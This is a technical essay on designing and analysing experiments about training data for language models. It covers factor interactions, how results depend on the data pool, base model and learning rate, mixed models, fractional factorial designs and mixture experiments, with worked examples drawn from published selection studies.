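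The full version of the model multiplies n_new by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the added examples resemble the original ones. The number is 0 for unrelated examples, so they leave s unchanged. This fits a further experiment, in which general instruction data had no effect and modern names for the same species as the old names had the strongest effect. The regression does not explain another experiment, in which enough examples transmitted a trait without any contrasting data.

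Most selection methods score each example separately and keep the highest-scoring ones, which assumes that an example is worth about the same whatever else is in the set. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the value of 600 examples depended almost entirely on the other 20,000. This is an extreme case, because they designed the two kinds of examples to contrast with each other. Ordinary data sets can contain similar contrasts, for instance if all the examples from one source share a distinctive prompt format.

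### When interactions are small enough to ignore

Many statisticians would reply that interactions are usually modest, and that experience supports planning on that basis. Li (2006), in *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. It quantifies three patterns that experimenters had already noticed:

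- *Effect sparsity*: only a few of the possible effects are large.
- *Hierarchy*: main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor ones.
- *Heredity*: two factors are more likely to interact if they also have main effects.

Li also found that most of the sizeable two-factor interactions were synergistic, meaning that when experimenters set the factors to raise the outcome, the interactions usually raised it further. DEITA's shortfall is in the opposite direction, which is a small additional reason to suspect that it comes from overlapping selections or chance.

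A fairly large interaction can leave a yes-or-no decision unchanged. With two factors at two levels each, the effect of one factor is its main effect plus half the interaction at one level of the other factor, and minus half the interaction at the other level. These two effects have the same sign as long as the interaction is less than twice the main effect. If a filter produced the gains in Gelman's example, 0.15 under one condition and 0.25 under another, a developer would adopt it either way. The interaction matters more when the filter is expensive, because the smaller gain might not justify the expense.

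Ignoring interactions is safest when the factors work in different ways. Kahan and colleagues suggest that trial designers choose treatments that act along different pathways or at different times. Correcting wrong answers in mathematics examples probably interacts little with varying the tone of letters. Two filters that compete for places in the same 6,000 examples are much more likely to interact, as are two metrics that both favour long responses. Engineering experiments offer limited guidance because an engineer can usually set temperature and pressure independently, while selecting text for one property often changes others.

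A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out an interaction. In the 24-run experiment with Qwen2-7B, the 95% interval for an interaction extends about 1.4 points either way, so an estimate of zero would still be compatible with an interaction larger than the 1-point main effect. The number of possible pairwise interactions also grows quickly, from 3 with three factors to 15 with six, and testing all 15 at the usual significance threshold makes a false positive likely.

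Testing each property alone and combining only those that help, a shortcut based on heredity, would have failed with the bird names because neither property did much alone. A full factorial experiment would have shown large main effects for both, because the average for each property includes the cell where they occur together.

Changing one factor at a time can also make sense when the goal is to find a better recipe rather than to estimate effects. In an *adaptive* version, the team keeps each change that improves the score and tries the next change on top of it. *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* compares this approach with a standard factorial method in simulations based on 27 engineering experiments. The adaptive approach does better when random error is less than a quarter of the factor effects, or when interactions are large. For a gain of 0.35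 on MT-Bench, σ would have to be below 0.09 to meet the error condition. With a σ of 0.80 points on the benchmarks that Xia and colleagues used, each change would have to raise the score by more than 3 points. Most alignment-data studies are too noisy to meet this condition unless they repeat the runs at each step.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether two factors interact can depend on how a study expresses the score. Suppose a model's win rate against a fixed opponent changes as follows:

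| | Without diversity filter | With diversity filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Without quality filter** | 50% | 80% |
| **With quality filter** | 70% | 92% |

The quality filter adds 20 percentage points to the win rate without the diversity filter and 12 with it, so the interaction is −8 points. It raises the odds (the ratio of wins to losses) from 1.0 to 2.3 without the diversity filter and from 4.0 to 11.5 with it, which multiplies them by 2.3 and 2.9 respectively. The filters therefore weaken each other's effects when measured in percentage points, but strengthen them when measured as multiples of the odds.

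This matters in practice because logistic regression, a common method for analysing wins and losses, works with the logarithm of the odds. *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) discusses how an interaction can have a positive coefficient in such a regression but a negative effect on the probability. Two papers could therefore report interactions with opposite signs from the same win rates.

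The right scale for measuring an interaction depends on the decision. Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many more users will get a good answer. Log-odds may be better for predicting what the filters would do to a much stronger or weaker model, since percentages have less room to rise near 100. The team should choose the scale before it sees the results and publish the score of every cell, so that readers can calculate the interaction on another scale.

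If a filter improves the model on one pool and makes it worse on another, no rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order can remove that interaction. These reversals should concern developers most, because the sign of the average effect is a poor guide to whether the filter will help on a particular pool.

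## How data effects depend on the pool, base model and training settings

The base model, data pool and learning rate are experimental factors, and a finding about training data can reverse when one of them changes. A study that holds all three fixed cannot detect such a reversal.

### Strong and weak pools in DEITA

Liu and colleagues compared selection rules on two pools, which few selection studies do. The weaker pool held 52,000 examples from Alpaca, 23,000 from FLAN (older language-processing data sets rewritten as instructions), 15,000 from Dolly and 10,000 from OpenAssistant. The table shows how far each rule's MT-Bench score was above or below that of random selection from the same pool.

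| Selection rule | Strong pool | Weak pool |
|---|---|---|
| Longest requests | +0.05 | −0.93 |
| Highest perplexity | −1.78 | −3.04 |
| Highest IFD | +0.07 | −2.47 |
| Most tags | +0.34 | +0.05 |
| Evol Complexity | +0.43 | +0.64 |
| Evol Quality | +0.35 | +0.74 |
| Embedding filter | +0.35 | +0.34 |

The IFD rule looks harmless on the strong pool, but on the weak pool it produced a model that scored 2.46 out of 10. The interaction between pool and rule is 2.54 points. It is estimated from four single runs, so its standard error is 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of scores across repeated runs. The interaction is significant at the 5% level unless σ exceeds 0.65, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The interactions for the request-length and tag rules are 0.98 and 0.29 points, which are significant only if σ is below 0.25 and 0.07 respectively. The tag rule may therefore have done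 equally well on both pools.

In a pool of competent answers, a high IFD may indicate a demanding request. In a weaker pool, a high IFD probably also occurs for answers that are wrong, irrelevant or only a word long, because the request barely helps the model predict them.

The two pools differ in more than quality. A selection of 6,000 examples is the top 2% of the strong pool but the top 6% of the weak one. Liu and colleagues also trained their Evol scorers on examples from Alpaca, which makes up half of the weak pool, so the scorers may have been more accurate there. Evol Complexity still gained 0.36 on the weak pool when selection was limited to a random half of it, but a similar restriction on the strong pool left it slightly below random selection.

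### Data sets, budgets and benchmarks

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) applied four selection methods to four data sets at several budgets, giving more than 60 configurations, and trained LLaMA-7B on each selection. The methods were DEITA, AlpaGasus (which keeps the examples that GPT-3.5 grades highest), Cherry (which ranks examples by IFD) and choosing the longest responses. The researchers drew three random subsets for each comparison.

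On AlpacaEval, only DEITA beat random selection throughout. On Dolly, Cherry was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a developer who tested the methods on 5,000 examples to save money would have picked the wrong one for 10,000.

Some of that reversal may be noise. Dolly has only 15,000 examples, so any two selections of 10,000 share at least half their examples and should produce similar models. Diddee and Ippolito also used only 300 of AlpacaEval's instructions, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of up to 6 points.

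Results also varied by benchmark. Random selection came last on MMLU for every data set, but was competitive on an average of seven tasks that included MMLU. Results on AlpacaEval and IFEval, which are both meant to measure instruction following, were weakly correlated at the smallest budget and almost negatively correlated at the largest. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model recognises the better of two responses, training on the whole data set beat training on any selected subset. Selection also didn't always save money, since running DEITA cost about twice as much as fine-tuning on everything for three of the four data sets.

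### Selection from millions of examples

Developers often choose hundreds of thousands of examples from pools of millions. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested selection at that scale in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. Their main pool held 5.8 million examples, the unfiltered sources of the open data set Tülu 2. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and averaged the scores on seven benchmarks.

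RDS+, the method that did best, needs examples of the target tasks, between 8 and 500 for each benchmark. It runs every pool example and every target example through a language model and averages the final layer's activations, giving later tokens more weight. It then cycles through the target examples, each time adding the most similar pool example not yet selected. To build one data set for all seven benchmarks, it also cycles through the tasks.

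The first two columns below use a separate selection for each benchmark where the method allows it, and the last uses one selection for all seven.

| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, as in the pool | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Highest IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
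| Similarity, NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Similarity, GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Perplexity and IFD did worse than random selection in every case, and worse still when the pool was larger. RDS+ improved by 4.1 points. A larger pool contains closer matches to any target, but also more extreme examples by any other measure. If a score is only loosely related to usefulness, choosing the top 0.2% instead of the top 5% can make results worse.

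These results are compatible with those of Diddee and Ippolito, who tested methods meant to improve a model generally rather than on a specific target. Ivison and colleagues gave RDS+ samples of the evaluation tasks. Over half of its total lead over balanced random selection in the last column comes from the school mathematics test GSM8K, on which it scored 35.2% against 21.8%. Diddee and Ippolito suggest that selection is more useful when the developer has a specific objective. However, having a target does not guarantee an improvement, since NV-Embed used the same target examples and scored lower than balanced random selection in the last column.

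NV-Embed beat unbalanced random selection but not balanced random selection, which draws equally from every source. One source supplies about 70% of the pool, and balancing alone raised the score by 3 points.

Ivison and colleagues tested whether RDS+ needs samples of the actual benchmarks by replacing them with prompts from Arena Hard, a separate set of difficult chat requests. On the Tülu 2 pool, RDS+ worked almost as well with these prompts, scoring 50.4, or 2.9 points above balanced random selection. When they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and a pool built from the sources of Tülu 3, RDS+ scored 76.1 with benchmark samples but 67.3 with Arena Hard prompts, well below the 74.7 for balanced random selection. Both the pool and the base model changed, so either or both could have caused the reversal.

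Whether IFD beat random selection depended as much on the benchmark as on the pool. With 326,000 examples, IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval and balanced random selection scored 43.2. On SQuAD, a reading test that compares answers word by word, IFD scored 17.0 and random selection 87.9. IFD favoured ChatGPT conversations, so the model may have answered SQuAD questions correctly but in full sentences, and lost credit for the extra words.

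Ivison and colleagues averaged three runs for random selection but ran every other method, including RDS+, only once. If the standard deviation between runs were about 0.9 points, as in one of the experiments with repeated random draws, RDS+'s 3.4-point lead over balanced random selection would be statistically significant, but its 1.4-point lead on the Tülu 3 pool would not.

### How a learning rate reverses a ranking

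The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Researchers usually use the same learning rate for every data recipe, for the sake of fairness. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that the choice of that rate can determine which recipe performs best.

Researchers pretrained GPT2-Small, a model with 125 million parameters, on the web corpus DCLM and on a version from which they had removed more documents with repeated phrases. At the lower of two similar learning rates, DCLM gave better results on both validation loss and the average of five benchmarks, but at the slightly higher rate, the more heavily filtered version did better on both. Each result is an average over three seeds. Both learning rates were ordinary choices, so two careful teams could have published opposite findings about deduplication.

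A calculation for one training step suggests why. The step moves the weights by −η∇ℓ, where η is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the training loss. Expanding the validation loss to second order gives

change in validation loss ≈ −ηa + (η²/2)b,

where a = ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ and b = ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ. The *alignment*, a, measures how well the direction that lowers the training loss also lowers the validation loss. The *curvature* term, b, uses the matrix H of second derivatives of the validation loss, and measures how quickly the benefit runs out as the step gets longer. For two data sets, the predicted changes are equal when

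η = 2(a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ − b₂).

Suppose data set 1 has a = 1.0 and b = 10, and data set 2 has a = 0.9 and b = 6. They lower the loss equally at η = 0.05. At η = 0.02, data set 1 lowers it more, by 0.0180 compared with 0.0168. At η = 0.08, data set 2 lowers it more, by 0.053 compared with 0.048.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the question itself needs changing. In practice, a data team recommends a recipe and a training team then tunes the settings for it, so the best recipe is the one with the lowest loss after its own tuning:

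best recipe = argminᵢ [ min over λ of ℓ_val(θ(Dᵢ; λ)) ].

Here Dᵢ is the data from recipe i, λ is the training settings, and θ(Dᵢ; λ) is the resulting model. Comparing recipes at a single λ favors whichever recipe suits those settings. When Wang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on six mixtures of higher- and lower-quality web text, a 70:30 mixture looked best at a learning rate of 0.003. When each mixture was trained at its own best learning rate, the 70:30 mixture had a validation loss more than 0.05 higher than the 50:50 mixture.

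### Ranking recipes at a tiny learning rate

Tuning the training settings for every data recipe takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues searched 72 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for their larger models, and completed more than 20,000 training runs overall. To save compute, they propose instead training small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, around 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, and ranking the recipes by validation loss.

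They tested this on 23 pretraining recipes: ten mixtures of sources, three well-known corpora, six levels of quality filtering and four of deduplication. At standard learning rates, the correlation between the small models' rankings of the recipes and those of a tuned 774-million-parameter model was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order. At learning rates below 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92 for all three families of small model. Choosing the recipe that ranked first at the standard rate could raise the large model's validation loss by more than 0.25. The low rate also reduced variation between random seeds.

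This is strong evidence for choosing between broadly different recipes but weaker evidence for choosing between similar ones. Even with a rank correlation of 0.95 among 23 recipes, a recipe's two ranks differ by about two places on average.

The one-step calculation explains the problem but does not justify the remedy. At a tiny learning rate, the ranking depends only on a. At the best rate, η = a/b, the loss falls by a²/(2b), which also depends on the curvature b. In the example above, the tuned gains are 0.050 for the first data set and 0.068 for the second, so the tiny rate would pick the wrong one. Wang and colleagues prove a more general result for random-feature models, which are simple networks that train only their last layer. If these networks are wide enough and the rate is small enough, they rank two data sets in the same order as an infinitely wide network would. For real language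 models, the evidence for the remedy comes from the 23 recipes.

Wang and colleagues' method of training at a low learning rate may not carry over to instruction tuning. They studied pretraining in which the model sees each text once, and they leave repeated data as an open problem. DEITA made six passes over its data, and Ivison and colleagues made two. A model fine-tuned at a hundredth of the usual learning rate would also barely differ from the pretrained one, so it might not yet answer questions reliably, leaving a judge little to grade. A team could instead measure the loss on held-out responses, but that favors data that resembles those responses, whether or not people would prefer the resulting model.

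It is safer for a fine-tuning study to train every recipe at three or four learning rates and publish all the scores. If one recipe leads at every rate, the choice of rate doesn't matter. If the order changes, the team can choose each recipe's rate using questions outside the benchmark, then compare the tuned models on the benchmark.

### Ten data sets on ten base models

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, tested how far the effects of data sets carry over from one base model to another. They fine-tuned 12 base models, developed for English, Chinese or Japanese and with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten English data sets. The main experiment used 1,000 examples from each data set. Including runs that varied the method and amount of data, they trained 1,070 models. They report results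 mainly for ten base models on 12 benchmarks.

Some effects held across most of the models. Alpaca and UltraChat, two sets of general requests, usually improved scores. Mathematics examples helped with mathematics, and one of the two sets of programming examples helped with programming and several other tasks. The three FLAN sets lowered most scores. Five underlying patterns accounted for over 90% of the variation in how data sets affected benchmarks, which implies that the models responded in broadly similar ways. Responses were especially similar among models from the same family, while the language a model was developed for made little difference.

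Other effects depended on the model. Some models gained from nearly every data set, while others hardly gained from any. Two data sets could have similar effects on one model and conflicting effects on another. Relationships between benchmarks were more stable, since a model that improved on one mathematics test usually improved on the other. Harada and colleagues report that this contrast is significant (p < 0.01), but their test compares correlations between pairs of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and each model appears in nine, so the pairs are not independent and the p-value is probably too small. Random variation between runs can also make a data effect look specific to one model.

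Harada and colleagues found that data sets with lower perplexity for the base model tended to improve it more. This agrees with DEITA and with Ivison and colleagues' experiments, in which selecting for high perplexity worked poorly. The finding is weaker evidence that low perplexity causes the improvement, because the ten data sets also differ in subject, format and response length.

### Separating an average effect from its spread

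When the effect of training data varies between base models, a developer with one model wants to know the effect on that model. A paper that recommends the data to everybody needs to report the average effect across base models and how much individual models differ from it.

A *mixed model* estimates both. It treats the data set as a *fixed factor*, because the researchers care about these particular data sets, and the base model as a *random factor*, because they want to generalise to base models they did not train. The score of base model b, fine-tuned on data set d with seed s, is

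score = μ + δ_d + B_b + I_bd + ε_bds.

Here δ_d is the average effect of the data set, B_b is the general quality of the base model, I_bd is how much the data set's effect on this base model differs from its average effect, and ε_bds is random variation between runs. As before, B_b cancels in a comparison of two data sets on one base model. σBD is the standard deviation of the data effect across base models.

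Ivison and colleagues tested whether RDS+, which uses a language model to measure similarity, selects better data when that model is larger. The table compares the data selected with the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, using the average benchmark score of eight models trained on each selection.

| Trained model | 7B selector | 70B selector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 52.0 | 53.7 | +1.7 |
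| Llama 2 7B | 45.1 | 45.4 | +0.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.0 | 54.3 | −2.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4 | 72.3 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.4 | 68.4 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.1 | 83.2 | +0.1 |
| OLMo 2, smaller | 57.5 | 57.1 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 66.7 | 64.9 | −1.8 |

A team would have concluded that the larger selector is worth having if it had trained only Qwen 2.5, but that it does harm if it had trained only Llama 2 13B. Across the eight models, the average difference is −0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.45 between models and a standard error of 0.51 (1.45/√8). The 95% interval for the average is −1.8 to 0.6. For one new base model, the difference could plausibly be from −4 to 3, because that prediction also includes the spread between models. Both ranges are probably too narrow, since the eight models come from only four families.

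The standard deviation of 1.45 includes both σBD and run-to-run variation (σ). Each difference is between two runs, so its variance is σBD² + 2σ². If σ were 0.9, σBD would be about 0.7. If σ were just above 1.0, run-to-run variation would explain all the spread, and the larger selector might have the same effect on every model.

Statisticians call this arrangement a *split-plot design*. In farming trials, a treatment such as irrigation has to cover a large plot, while different fertilisers can go on strips within it. The base model corresponds to the large plot and the data set to the strip. Data effects are estimated relatively precisely because they are compared within a base model. Testing a claim about the base models themselves, such as that larger ones gain less from selection, requires comparing base models, so the sample size is the number of base models, however many runs each one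 receives.

The analysis has to fit the claim, which may cover only the base models tested or base models in general. Suppose a team trains four base models on two data sets with three seeds each, for 24 runs, and that σBD is 1 point and σ is 0.8. To show that one data set is better on average for these four models, the team must observe a difference of about 0.7 points. To show that it is better for base models in general, the team must observe a difference of about 1.9 points, because it has only four measurements of the effect. Using the 24 runs for 12 base models with one seed each would lower the threshold for the general claim to about 1.0. Using more base models is therefore usually better than using more seeds when the aim is a general recommendation. It is also affordable in fine-tuning research, where the team can download base models that others have pretrained.

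### When every combination has one run

The design with 12 base models estimates the average effect well, but it has only one run for each combination of base model and data set, so no analysis can separate I_bd from ε_bds. If a data set does unusually well on one model, we can't tell whether it suits that model or the run was lucky.

In a large pretraining experiment, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (*Mix, Don't Tune*, 2026) trained models on a small amount of Arabic text mixed with English. They varied how many times the Arabic text could repeat (seven levels), the weight decay (five) and the learning rate (five). They trained each combination once at each of several model sizes, then calculated how much of the variance in the loss on Arabic text came from each source.

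| Model size | Main effects | Two-factor interactions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 84% | 15% | 1% |
| 600 million | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| 1.43 billion | 12% | 50% | 39% |

The remainder combines the three-factor interaction with run-to-run variation. When it is 1%, both must be small, and the lack of repeated runs matters little. A remainder of 39% could mean that the best learning rate depends jointly on the weight decay and the amount of Arabic, or that some large models happened to train badly. Jeha and colleagues acknowledge that a single run per combination cannot separate the two. They add that their conclusions are safe because the remainder stays below 7%, but in their own results it exceeds 7% for the largest model.

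Most of that remainder came from five of the 25 combinations of weight decay and learning rate, which had unusually high losses at 1.43 billion parameters. Leaving them out reduced the remainder from 39% to about 4%. These five may fail every time at certain amounts of Arabic, which would be a real interaction, or they may be unstable settings that sometimes succeed.

The percentage of variance a factor explains depends on which levels the experimenter includes, as does the size of a main effect. For the largest model, 13 settings had an average loss within 12% of the best, and among these the amount of Arabic repetition explained 87% of the variance. Widening the limit to 14% added two settings and reduced that share to 52%.

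Training some combinations twice would separate interaction from chance. Two runs of the same combination differ only by chance, so half the average squared difference between them estimates σ², the variance due to chance. Subtracting this from the variance of the remainder leaves the part due to interaction. The repeats should include the combinations that look odd, because σ may be much larger there than in the rest of the grid.

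## Designs for when a full factorial is too expensive

Suppose a team can do at most 32 fine-tuning runs, and the standard deviation between runs of one recipe is 0.9 points, about the value for Llama3-8B across five random selections from OpenHermes. The team tests complexity, quality and diversity at two levels each, with four runs in each of the eight cells. The standard error is then 0.32 points for a main effect and 0.64 for an interaction. The smallest effects the team would detect with 80% power are 2.8 times as large, or about 0.9 points for a main effect and 1.8 for an interaction.

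Xia and colleagues treated a lead of more than 1 point over random selection as substantial, and 32 runs are just enough to detect a main effect of that size. With 32 runs, a gain of half a point would reach significance only about one time in three. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 100 runs.

The experiment can't reliably detect most interactions. A filter with a main effect of 0.9 points and an interaction of 1.8 adds 1.8 points under one condition and nothing under the other. For a filter with that main effect, the team can therefore count on detecting an interaction only if it eliminates the benefit under one condition. If the filter added 1.2 points under one condition and 0.6 under the other, the experiment would miss the difference about six times in seven.

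Adding a fourth property doesn't make the main effects less precise, but it doubles the number of cells, and therefore data sets, to 16. A sixth property would bring that number to 64, twice the number of runs.

### Eight cells for four properties

A *fractional factorial design* uses a balanced subset of the cells. To add response length to the experiment without adding cells, write the lower level of each property as −1 and the higher level as +1, and set length by multiplying the other three:

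L = C × Q × D.

| Cell | Complexity (C) | Quality (Q) | Diversity (D) | Response length (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | Average | Average | Short |
| 2 | High | Average | Average | Long |
| 3 | Average | High | Average | Long |
| 4 | Average | Average | High | Long |
| 5 | High | High | Average | Short |
| 6 | High | Average | High | Short |
| 7 | Average | High | High | Short |
| 8 | High | High | High | Long |

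Each property is high in four cells, and in those cells every other property is high twice and low twice, so the main effects aren't confounded with one another.

The drawback is that two-factor interactions are aliased in pairs. Complexity and quality are at matching levels in cells 1, 4, 5 and 8, and so are diversity and length. The contrast for the complexity–quality interaction therefore also measures the diversity–length interaction, and the team can estimate only their sum. Complexity–diversity is likewise aliased with quality–length, and quality–diversity with complexity–length.

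A design's *resolution*, written as a Roman numeral, measures how bad the aliasing is. It is the smallest number of factors whose levels multiply to the same value in every cell. Here C × Q × D × L is always +1, so the resolution is IV.

| Resolution | Main effects mix with | Two-factor interactions mix with |
|---|---|---|
| III | Two-factor interactions | Main effects |
| IV | Three-factor interactions | Other two-factor interactions |
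| V | Four-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions |

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) wrongly presents an eight-run plan for five factors as an example of resolution IV. Eight runs can achieve that resolution for at most four factors.

If the contrast for one of the inseparable pairs is large, a team can run the other eight cells, where L = −C × Q × D. These cells measure the difference between the two interactions instead of their sum. For example, if the contrast is 1.2 in the first half and 0.2 in the second, the complexity–quality interaction is 0.7 and the diversity–length interaction is 0.5.

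With 32 runs and four properties, the team could instead run all 16 cells twice. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) gives the classical result that a fractional and a full design with the same total number of runs are equally precise when the effects and error variance are constant. The half fraction needs eight fewer data sets but is no more precise. It makes sense if building data sets is the main expense, or if the team can afford only 8 or 12 runs. Otherwise the full design is better because it has no aliasing.

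### Two studies that used a fraction

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement of eight cells, with three runs in each, to test four aids for a coding agent that writes input files for GEOS, a simulator of underground rock and fluids. The aids were a search tool for the documentation, a check that blocks the agent from finishing with an invalid file, a validator that the agent can call while it works, and a memory sheet in the agent's prompt.

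They rejected one-at-a-time ablation, which adds or removes a single component, because it would miss the benefit of two aids that help only in combination, as search and the final check might. The half fraction would show that such an interaction existed but not which aids were responsible, because it uses the same contrast for search and the final check as for the validator and the memory sheet.

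The search tool lowered the score by 0.037 on 17 tasks, scored from 0 to 1 for similarity to a correct file. The effects of the other three factors were between −0.008 and +0.011. The published spread between runs implies a standard error of about 0.009 for a main effect, so only the search tool's harm is clearly distinguishable from noise. None of the three interaction contrasts is significant.

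Ho and colleagues then added a ninth cell with everything except search, and described it as the best combination predicted by the main effects. But by their own estimates, the best combination also leaves out the final check, and the fraction already included that cell. It scored 0.921 and the added cell scored 0.911, a difference well within the noise.

The same eight cells produced a different result on OpenFOAM, a fluid flow simulator. The four cells with the final check scored between 0.835 and 0.870, and the four without it scored between 0.681 and 0.697, although each cell was run only once. When one factor has a much larger effect than the others, as it did here, running a small fraction of the cells is enough to find it.

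*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the architecture and optimiser of a small language model in 32 runs. It used a resolution V design, training 16 of the 32 possible combinations with two seeds each, and measured loss on held-out text in nats (lower is better). The largest main effect was −0.098 nats, 27 times the run-to-run variation (σ = 0.0036). In the alignment example, a 1-point gain is only 1.1 times σ. Sengupta could therefore measure interactions with 32 runs, which would be too few for an instruction-tuning team to do so reliably.

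One of the five changes, a gate on the attention layers, lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the unmodified model, so a study that tested one change at a time would have kept it. But its average effect over the 16 combinations was to raise the loss by 0.002.

The measured pairwise interactions do not explain that discrepancy. If there were no higher-order interactions, the first seed's estimates imply that the gate alone should have raised the loss by about 0.001. The observed drop differs from that prediction by about four standard errors. The design relies on interactions among three or more changes being negligible, but they probably matter here, even if each is small. Training two seeds per cell cannot reveal this problem. It was detectable only because Sengupta also trained the unmodified model, which was not among the 16 cells.

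The repeats did correct another error, an overestimate of σ. With one run per cell, the 16 results fit 16 coefficients exactly and leave nothing for estimating σ. Sengupta first used a standard workaround, which assumes that most effects are zero and treats their spread as noise. It put σ near 0.020, almost six times too high, because many of the effects were not zero.

### Cells that are hard to fill

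Sengupta could switch each change on or off at will, but properties of text are harder to vary independently. Suppose the pool has 300,000 examples and each level of complexity, quality and length covers a fifth of it. Even if the three scores are unrelated, only 0.8% of the pool, or 2,400 examples, fits any given combination of levels. That is less than half of a 6,000-example budget, even before the team selects for diversity.

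Using thirds instead of fifths raises the number to about 11,000 but brings the levels closer together. If scores follow a bell curve, the top fifth averages 1.40 standard deviations above the middle fifth, while the top third averages 1.09 above the middle third. If benefits are proportional to that distance, every effect shrinks by 22%, and detecting each one takes about 65% more runs.

When two scores are correlated, some cells contain few examples. If quality and length were uncorrelated, 12,000 of 300,000 examples would be in both the top fifth for quality and the bottom fifth for length. That number falls to about 2,500 if the correlation is 0.5, and to about 500 if it is 0.7.

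The team can write the missing examples instead, by having a model shorten good answers or lengthen mediocre ones. The rewriting may change other properties too. Sarkar tested the effect of generators that cannot vary their factors independently, using pictures of coloured shapes. In one generator, changing the drawing style also made the object 30% larger or 21% smaller. An analysis of a vision model's errors then assigned more of the variation to style (its F-statistic rose from 2.4 to 7.1) and less to size (its F-statistic fell from 11.4 to 3.6). Similarly, a model told to improve an answer will often lengthen it, so a study of quality would attribute some of the effect of length to quality. The team should therefore measure every property in the finished data sets.

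If two properties remain correlated across the cells, a regression on their measured values can still separate their effects, but less precisely. A correlation of r multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.7 the variance roughly doubles, so 32 runs give about the same precision as 16 runs in which the properties are uncorrelated.

When some combinations of factor levels are impossible, a computer can search the rest for a *D-optimal* design, the subset that estimates the coefficients most precisely overall. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, planned a D-optimal set of 242 configurations but ran only 167 because of rate limits and database problems. All 22 main effects and 28 two-factor interactions could still be estimated, though with less power for a factor that had lost one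 of its four levels.

### Why shares of a mixture need another design

Many questions about alignment data concern proportions, such as how much of the training set should be mathematics. No factorial design fits these questions, because the shares must add up to one. Raising the share of mathematics lowers at least one other share, and the effect depends on which shares fall.

Statisticians treat this as a *mixture experiment*. The usual model, named after Henry Scheffé, has a linear term for each source and a term for each pair:

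expected score = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

Here xᵢ is the share of source i. The shares sum to 1, so the βᵢ terms absorb any constant and the model does not need a separate one. The coefficient βᵢ is the score after training on source i alone, and βᵢⱼ measures how far the score for a blend of sources i and j departs from the weighted average of their separate scores. For an equal blend, the departure is βᵢⱼ/4, because ½ × ½ = ¼.

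Take three sources with these invented scores:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 50 |
| Mathematics only | 44 |
| Code only | 46 |
| Half chat, half mathematics | 51 |
| Half chat, half code | 49 |
| Half mathematics, half code | 43 |

The average of chat and mathematics is 47, and the blend scores 51, so the coefficient for the pair is 4 × (51 − 47) = 16. The same calculation gives 4 for chat with code and −8 for mathematics with code. With c, m and k for the three shares,

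score = 50c + 44m + 46k + 16cm + 4ck − 8mk.

A mix of 60% chat, 20% mathematics and 20% code scores 50.1. Raising mathematics to 30% lowers the score to 49.7 if the extra mathematics replaces chat, but raises it to 50.7 if it replaces code. The best mix, 69% chat and 31% mathematics, scores 51.6. It contains no code, even though mathematics is the worst of the three sources when used alone.

Blends can also outperform both ingredients in real experiments. In a yarn-stretching example from NIST, the US standards agency, one material averages 11.7, another 9.4, and an equal blend of the two 15.3.

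With σ at 0.9 and five runs for each of the six data sets, a blend's departure from the average has a standard error of 0.49 points, so the team would reliably detect departures of about 1.4 points or more. It would find the 4-point gain from combining chat with mathematics but would probably miss the 1-point gain from combining chat with code.

### Seventeen domains and their interactions

Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, fitted this model to RegMix's public set of 512 pretrained language models. Each had 1 million non-embedding parameters and was trained on a different random mix of 17 domains. With 17 domains, the full model has 17 linear terms and 136 pairwise terms. The pairwise terms improved the fit far more than chance would explain, and a procedure that sets weak coefficients to zero kept 63 of them.

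The outcome was validation loss, so negative coefficients indicate better results. The four strongest interactions all pair general web text with a specialised source: scientific papers (−2.62), biomedical articles (−2.36), court opinions (−2.31) and computer code (−2.24). These sources looked poor on their linear terms but became useful when combined with web text. A few pairs did worse than expected, such as mathematics problems with biomedical abstracts (+1.62), which Mao and Du attribute to overlap or competition.

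Much of the apparent partnership between web text and the other domains may simply be diminishing returns on web text. If adding web text lowers the loss by less and less as its share x grows, the loss curve contains a term −k·x(1 − x). Because 1 − x is the sum of all the other shares, this term expands into an equal negative interaction between web text and every other domain. The seven strongest web-text coefficients are fairly similar, from −1.78 to −2.62, which is consistent with this explanation.

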